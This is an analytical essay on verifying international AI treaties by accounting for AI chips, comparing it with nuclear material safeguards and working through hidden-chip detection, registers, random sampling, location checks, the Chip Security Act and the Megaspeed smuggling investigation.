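### A threshold that moves

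Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium that a bomb needs, and plutonium doesn't become more explosive over time, so the IAEA has been able to keep its 8 kg threshold for decades.

Chips become more useful as algorithms improve. The superintelligence draft cites research which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. A quantity of concern of 10,000 chips would then have to fall to about 370 after three years to give the same protection. The decline may not be smooth. The same research credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving alone, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. This is one reason the draft would also restrict research on algorithms. The draft expects that without such a restriction, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and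 it doubts that anyone could or should monitor them.

If the parties define the threshold by the size of a frontier training run, it moves in the opposite direction. Starting from the same 10,000 chips, a stock of 10 million that grows 2.5-fold a year would give:

| Years from now | Stock, millions | Threshold for a fixed level of ability | Threshold for a fixed share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
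| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 3,300 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 63 | 1,100 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 156 | 370 | 1,250,000 |

By the third year, the account would need a standard error of 0.00007% under one definition and 0.24% under the other. Which definition to use depends on what the parties fear. The threshold has to fall if they worry that a certain level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, but it can rise with the frontier if they worry mainly about a rival getting ahead. An agreement that stopped larger training runs would also stop the frontier threshold from rising, which would remove the argument for a generous allowance.

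The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the training and cluster thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. This process is quick by the standards of arms control, but a country with enough missing chips to cause concern could block a stricter threshold when inspectors needed one.

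### Hidden chips need power

A few kilograms of plutonium can sit in a sealed container for decades and still be usable in a weapon, but hidden chips can't be used for training until someone powers, cools and connects them. Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic as having the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 160 megawatts.

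*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates the 300 megawatts that xAI's Colossus needed in March 2025 with the demand of 250,000 households. At that rate, 100,000 hidden chips would use as much electricity as 130,000 households, and 10,000 chips as much as 13,000. An intelligence agency would have a fair chance of noticing the larger site from its power lines or heat. For this reason, the AI Futures Project put its imagined Chinese project underneath a hydroelectric station. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.6 megawatts, as much as many factories use, so electricity is a much weaker clue when the quantity of concern is small.

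Electricity use is also becoming a weaker clue. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, computing performance per watt has improved by 34% a year. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which needs 16 megawatts now, would need less than 7 after three years of such progress. If a government keeps chips in a warehouse to use later, they draw no electricity.

A government might split the chips among small sites to avoid attention. With 16 chips per site, 10,000 chips would fill 625 sites, each using about as much power as 20 households. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tracking chips as more promising than hunting for secret data centres, and notes that distributed training can let many sites work together on one training run.

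Training a large model on scattered chips is hard for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Slow connections leave the chips idle much of the time, and a small site may not have enough memory for a large model. An isolated missing chip is therefore less dangerous than one in a large cluster, which is a reason to set the quantity of concern higher than arithmetic alone would give. But 0.1% of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²³ operations, half of what the superintelligence draft would allow anyone, so scattered chips would be a problem for an agreement that strict.

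### Old omissions and new ones

As the world's chip stock grows, the chips already missing become a smaller share of it. If 500,000 chips were missing from a stock of 10 million that grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be 5% of the total at first, 0.8% after two years and 0.3% after three. For an agreement that counts chips as shares of the total, waiting would solve much of the problem, provided that every new chip was registered.

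Growth doesn't help an agreement that uses absolute numbers, because the 500,000 chips would still exist and better algorithms would have made them more useful. If new chips are estimated instead of registered, growth also increases the error in the count. A 25% standard error is 2.5 million chips today but would be nearly 16 million after two years. No one can rely on growth continuing at this pace, either. It has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. A treaty that capped chip production would deliberately end this growth.

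Each nuclear balance starts from a new measurement of the plant's stock, but an outside estimate of chips adds each quarter's sales to a running total without ever recounting the stock. A chip left out of the records in 2023 is therefore still missing from the total in 2026, along with every chip left out since. A full physical inventory would provide a new starting point, but only for the chips that owners showed to the inspectors.

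The quantity of concern therefore has to apply to the total hidden since the account began. If it applied only to each year's losses, a country could hide 9,000 chips a year under a limit of 10,000 and have 27,000 after three years without breaking the rule. Plutonium diverted in small amounts also adds up, and it lasts far longer than chips do because its main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

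Hidden chips wear out, and their owner can't easily send them back to the manufacturer for repair. If they last four years on average and a country hides 9,000 a year, its stock of working hidden chips will level off at about 36,000. To keep the total below 10,000, inspectors would have to stop the country from hiding more than about 2,500 a year.

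## Checking chip records continuously

A country that hid a few thousand chips a year could build up a dangerous stock before inspectors finished counting the chips it had declared. At reprocessing plants, near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) shortens a similar delay by calculating a material balance every few days while the plant runs. The equivalent for chips would be a register that companies update whenever chips change hands. A computer would reconcile the entries as they arrived, and inspectors would physically check samples of chips between full counts.

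### Matching each transfer

The seller would enter the ID of every chip in a shipment, and the buyer would enter the IDs of the chips that arrived. If the seller lists 1,000 chips and the buyer lists 960, inspectors know which 40 chips are unaccounted for, which company last had them and what day they left. With plutonium, the shipper-receiver difference is only a weight, and measurement error at either end may have caused it.

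Matching records promptly would also reveal steady theft early. Suppose a stock of chips grows from 10 million to 25 million in a year. Companies would record 15 million deliveries, or about 290,000 a week. If staff got one ID in a thousand wrong and took two weeks to correct it, the register would contain about 580 innocent mismatches at any time. Someone who stole 10,000 chips a year from these shipments would add about 190 mismatches a week. At first these could pass for typing errors. But nobody can correct the entry for a chip that never arrived, so after ten weeks about 1,500 mismatches would be more than two weeks old. Without theft there would be almost none that old.

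Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) is poor at detecting a steady theft, because the losses look the same as a bias in the plant's instruments. A chip register has no instrument bias, so a slow theft leaves a growing list of overdue entries.

Matching works only if at least one of the two companies is honest. A buyer can confirm a delivery and then pass the chips to a smuggler, and the two entries will still agree. The factory could also leave chips off the register before the first sale.

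### Baker's layers

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked through the ways a State could cheat on a chip account and matched each with checks, most of which have close counterparts in nuclear arms control. In Baker's hypothetical treaty, a State must ensure that its advanced AI chips have certain design features, including a unique ID. It must tell an international body where the chips and the machines that make them are. It must also keep chips of data centre quality in declared factories, data centres, stores or scrapping facilities, except for limited periods in transit. This last rule greatly simplifies inspections, because such a chip anywhere else is a violation, whoever owns it.

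The first group of checks covers the routes by which chips could reach a hidden site:

| What a State might do | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Under-report a factory's output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, checks on everything leaving the factory |
| Put undeclared machines in a declared factory | Searches for machines, comparison of the building with its declared layout, records of machine purchases |
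| Build a secret factory | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |
| Remove chips from a data centre or store | Random checks of registered chips, video cameras |
| Remove chips in transit | Video during the journey, random checks at data centres and stores |
| Pretend to destroy chips | Inspectors and cameras at the scrapping facility, or a long storage period first |

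If chips got through, inspectors would try to find them. To find secret data centres, they would use satellite images and records of equipment purchases, and demand access to suspicious buildings. They would also search declared data centres, where extra chips could share the existing power and cooling. A State might hide chips there among the declared servers, in a room that supposedly contains none, or in a secret room. It might also move them during the inspection. Inspectors would therefore count the chips in the server rooms, read some of the IDs, compare the building with its plans and watch the exits while they worked.

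A third group of checks is meant to detect tampering. Inspectors would pick registered chips at random and examine them for alterations, and cameras might catch someone tampering with them.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. If the layers were independent, five that each caught half of all violations would together catch 97%. But cameras, searches and random checks all depend on the State letting inspectors in, so a State that shut them out would disable several layers at once. Baker thinks some layers could detect a given violation at least 90% of the time, but bases this on nuclear experience, not trials with chips. Baker offers the design as proof that verification is possible with familiar methods and does not recommend it as policy.

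### How many chips to check

Random checks are the cheapest part of this system to analyse. If M chips are missing from a register of N, one random check has a chance of M/N of picking a missing chip. The chance that n checks all miss is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. To find at least one missing chip with probability p, inspectors therefore need

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

With 1% of the recorded chips missing and p at 95%, n is 298. The answer is about 300 whether the register contains 100,000 chips or 100 million, in the same way that an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. But a quantity of concern is usually a fixed number of chips, and then the size of the register matters:

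| Chips on the register | Checks if 1% are missing | Checks if 10,000 are missing | Checks if 1,000 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The throughput problem returns in the last two columns, because a stock ten times larger needs ten times as many checks. But the problem is milder than at Rokkasho, where no amount of extra measurement would let the annual balance reliably reveal a loss of 8 kg. With chips, inspectors can always become more certain by checking more of them. To detect a loss of 1,000 chips, they have to check about 0.3% of a large stock, however large it is.

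Baker used a version of the same formula to compare the workload with that of nuclear inspections. If a violation required between 10,000 and 100,000 chips and the world had 2.5 billion of them, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting it. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA examines about 165,000 items and seals a year. Baker also assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, in which case 30,000 checks in a stock of 10 million would reduce the owners' computing capacity by less than 0.1%.

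Detecting missing chips sooner takes more checks. Suppose inspectors spread the 30,000 checks evenly over a year, at 2,500 a month, and 1,000 chips disappear just before the year begins. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is 22% after the first month and 78% after six. It reaches 95% only at the end of the year, by which time the thief could have finished a long training run. For a 95% chance of finding one within a month, inspectors would need to make 30,000 checks every month.

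Stealing slowly helps a chip thief less than it helps a thief at a plutonium plant. If the same 1,000 chips disappear in twelve equal monthly lots, the chance of detection by the end of the year falls from 95% to 80%. A stolen chip stays missing, so every later sample is another chance to detect the loss. At Rokkasho, more frequent balances would barely improve the odds of detecting a slow theft.

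The formula assumes that every chip on the register is equally likely to be picked, which is hard to arrange when the chips are in hundreds of buildings. Suppose 10 million chips are spread evenly over 500 sites, and all 1,000 missing ones come from the same site. Inspectors who visit 50 sites have at most a 10% chance of finding the gap, even if they check every chip at those sites. If they instead check 59 chips at each of the 500 sites, they make about the same number of checks as before and again have a 95% chance of finding a gap.

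Inspectors also need to arrive with little warning, because a State with a day's notice could fetch the chosen chips from a hidden site. An operator could claim that any chips the inspectors asked for had just left. Baker would therefore require data centres and stores to keep each chip for a minimum period, which resembles an existing IAEA procedure.

Honest mistakes are a bigger problem. If one registered chip in a thousand is missing for an innocent reason, such as a wrong entry or an unreported breakdown, then 30,000 checks will turn up about 30 missing chips. A theft of 1,000 chips would raise the expected number from 30 to 33, which is too small a difference to detect from the totals. Inspectors would have to check about a million chips to detect the theft by counting alone. It would be far easier to find out what happened to each of the 33 missing chips.

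### Chips that nobody recorded

Inspectors who sample a register can discover that a recorded chip is missing, but even checking every entry would not reveal a chip that was never recorded.

Frequent updates don't reveal chips left out of the opening declaration either. If a State declares 10 million chips when the register opens and withholds another 500,000, those 500,000 will be missing from every balance, even if the register is updated hourly. Listing chips that owners have already thrown away is an easier mistake to correct, because random checks will find that they are gone. So after years of sampling, the errors that remain in the opening stock will mostly be omissions, which benefit a State that is hiding chips.

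To find chips missing from the register, inspectors have to start from something other than the register. In a data centre, they can pick chips from the racks and look up their IDs, as company auditors trace goods from the shelf to the books. This can reveal unregistered chips, but only at declared sites.

The factory is the best place to check new chips, because few companies make advanced chips and every chip has to leave a factory. Inspectors could compare the wafers and materials going in with the dies coming out and the IDs on the register. They would have the factory's own record of how many dies failed, whereas outsiders have to guess the yield. The comparison would not cover chips that left the factory before inspections began.

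Electricity use is a rougher check, best suited to large discrepancies. At about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a declared site with 20,000 H100s would need 32 megawatts. Hiding another 1,000 among them would add 5%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily mask. Power requirements can also show that a recorded destination is implausible. In the Supermicro smuggling case, as Grunewald notes, the servers that a Bangkok company reportedly received would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred in total. Anyone who compared the sales records with that capacity could have asked where the servers were going.

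Chip inspectors would probably depend on intelligence agencies to find secret data centres. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Its ordinary accounting and inspections did not lead it to the sites in any of the four countries. Four cases is a small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from countries without the stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA introduced later. The count also omits any facility that everyone missed. Still, it would be unwise to expect a chip inspectorate to find secret data centres from its own records.

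The IAEA tries to make up for gaps in any one source by comparing several. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency evaluates each State about once a year by comparing the State's declarations, inspectors' findings, and information from elsewhere, such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec also considered whether each of 24 of the agency's tools could work for AI.

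The closest match to a chip register is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material in an area. Krawec's version for data centres would cover processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems as well as AI chips. The wider list could help find omissions, because a State that hid 10,000 chips would also have to account for the networking equipment and cooling it bought for them. But Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low, because it needs an international body with the power to make companies report. The body would keep the reports confidential, as the IAEA does with States' declarations.

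Krawec thinks a public database of open-source information is much more feasible, because researchers could build one without permission. The IAEA's system collects new information twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. A database for AI could include shipping information on computing hardware. It would be too incomplete to use for accounting, but it might help inspectors find an undeclared site.

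### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips could report their locations between inspections. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the message gets to the chip and back within a millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

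Nvidia has begun to move towards continuous checking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses reply times and other server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By comparison, Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025.

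Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

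A chip can respond to a location check only if it is switched on and connected, so one that doesn't respond could be in China, in a warehouse or broken. But location checks could still save inspectors a lot of work. Suppose 99% of 10 million registered chips respond from the right place and nobody can fake the responses. Any missing chips must then be among the 100,000 that didn't respond. If 1,000 are missing, they make up 1% of that group, and inspectors need only about 300 random checks to find one, instead of the 30,000 they would need if they sampled from all 10 million. The saving disappears if smugglers can forge responses, so inspectors would still have to sample some of the chips that respond.

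The US Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The Commerce Department would have to set rules for keeping track of exported AI chips, either by following their location or by monitoring inventories. Legislators introduced the Act in May 2025, and it was not yet law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders have agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good.

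Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the draft allowed for inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. The choice among these methods matters more than the label. A company's statement is an unverified declaration, like a nuclear plant operator's figures before anyone checks them. An inspection can establish that a chip is present on one day. Location signals can establish this every hour, but only for chips that are running.

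The industry disputes whether the signals are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could do the tracking. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia decided to extend Fleet Intelligence two weeks later, which suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible. But software that works for cooperative customers may fail against a government trying to defeat it.

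The Act would also leave out most of what an international account needs. It covers only exports, so chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes itself would not be on any list another government could check.

### What anyone knows about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, has been checked more than most buyers of AI chips. The evidence includes reported purchases, a seller's count and official suspicions, which are easy to confuse.

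| Claim | Source of the claim | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025 | Press reports | A total for imports, without IDs |
| About 86,000 were on site in late 2025 and 50,000 were not | Nvidia's audit | A gap at the time of the audit |
| "Substantially" all the chips have since turned up | Nvidia | An explanation, without a revised count or a list |
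| There is a significant risk of diversion | US Commerce Department | Grounds for restricting sales, not a finding that diversion occurred |
| Megaspeed may have broken export controls | US investigators | An open criminal investigation |
| Megaspeed smuggled nothing | Megaspeed | A denial |

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave an unusual public account of the Megaspeed investigation on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but announced no charges against Megaspeed and no finding that chips went to China.

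A week later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule refers to a "significant risk" of diversion and does not say that any took place. Some news reports went further. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says US authorities allege that Megaspeed has diverted chips to China. Singapore is continuing its own investigation.

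Grunewald quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The second statement was about smuggling in general, so it does not contradict the first and is not an admission about Megaspeed.

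Continuous records could have revealed the discrepancy sooner. Megaspeed's reported imports began in 2023, but Nvidia's audit took place only in late 2025. If every data centre operator had had to confirm the IDs of arriving chips, the two that denied having Megaspeed's servers would have contradicted the records within days of the supposed delivery, and investigators would have had a list of the chips in question.

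Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier purchases, that is around 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. If a company buys chips from a reseller, the manufacturer's sales records won't show the purchase, but a register of every transfer would if both the reseller and the buyer reported it.

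A small sample would have been enough in this case. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips really were gone, seven random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. To make those checks, investigators needed a list of chip IDs and the right to see any chip on it at short notice.

Investigators could now use the same method to test Nvidia's explanation. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Some people will doubt a census run by the company's own lawyers. If US or Singaporean investigators instead picked 300 IDs at random from the import records and saw all 300 chips, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,400 of the 136,000 were missing. The test would work only if someone could reconstruct a complete list of the imports,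 including chips that Megaspeed bought from resellers.
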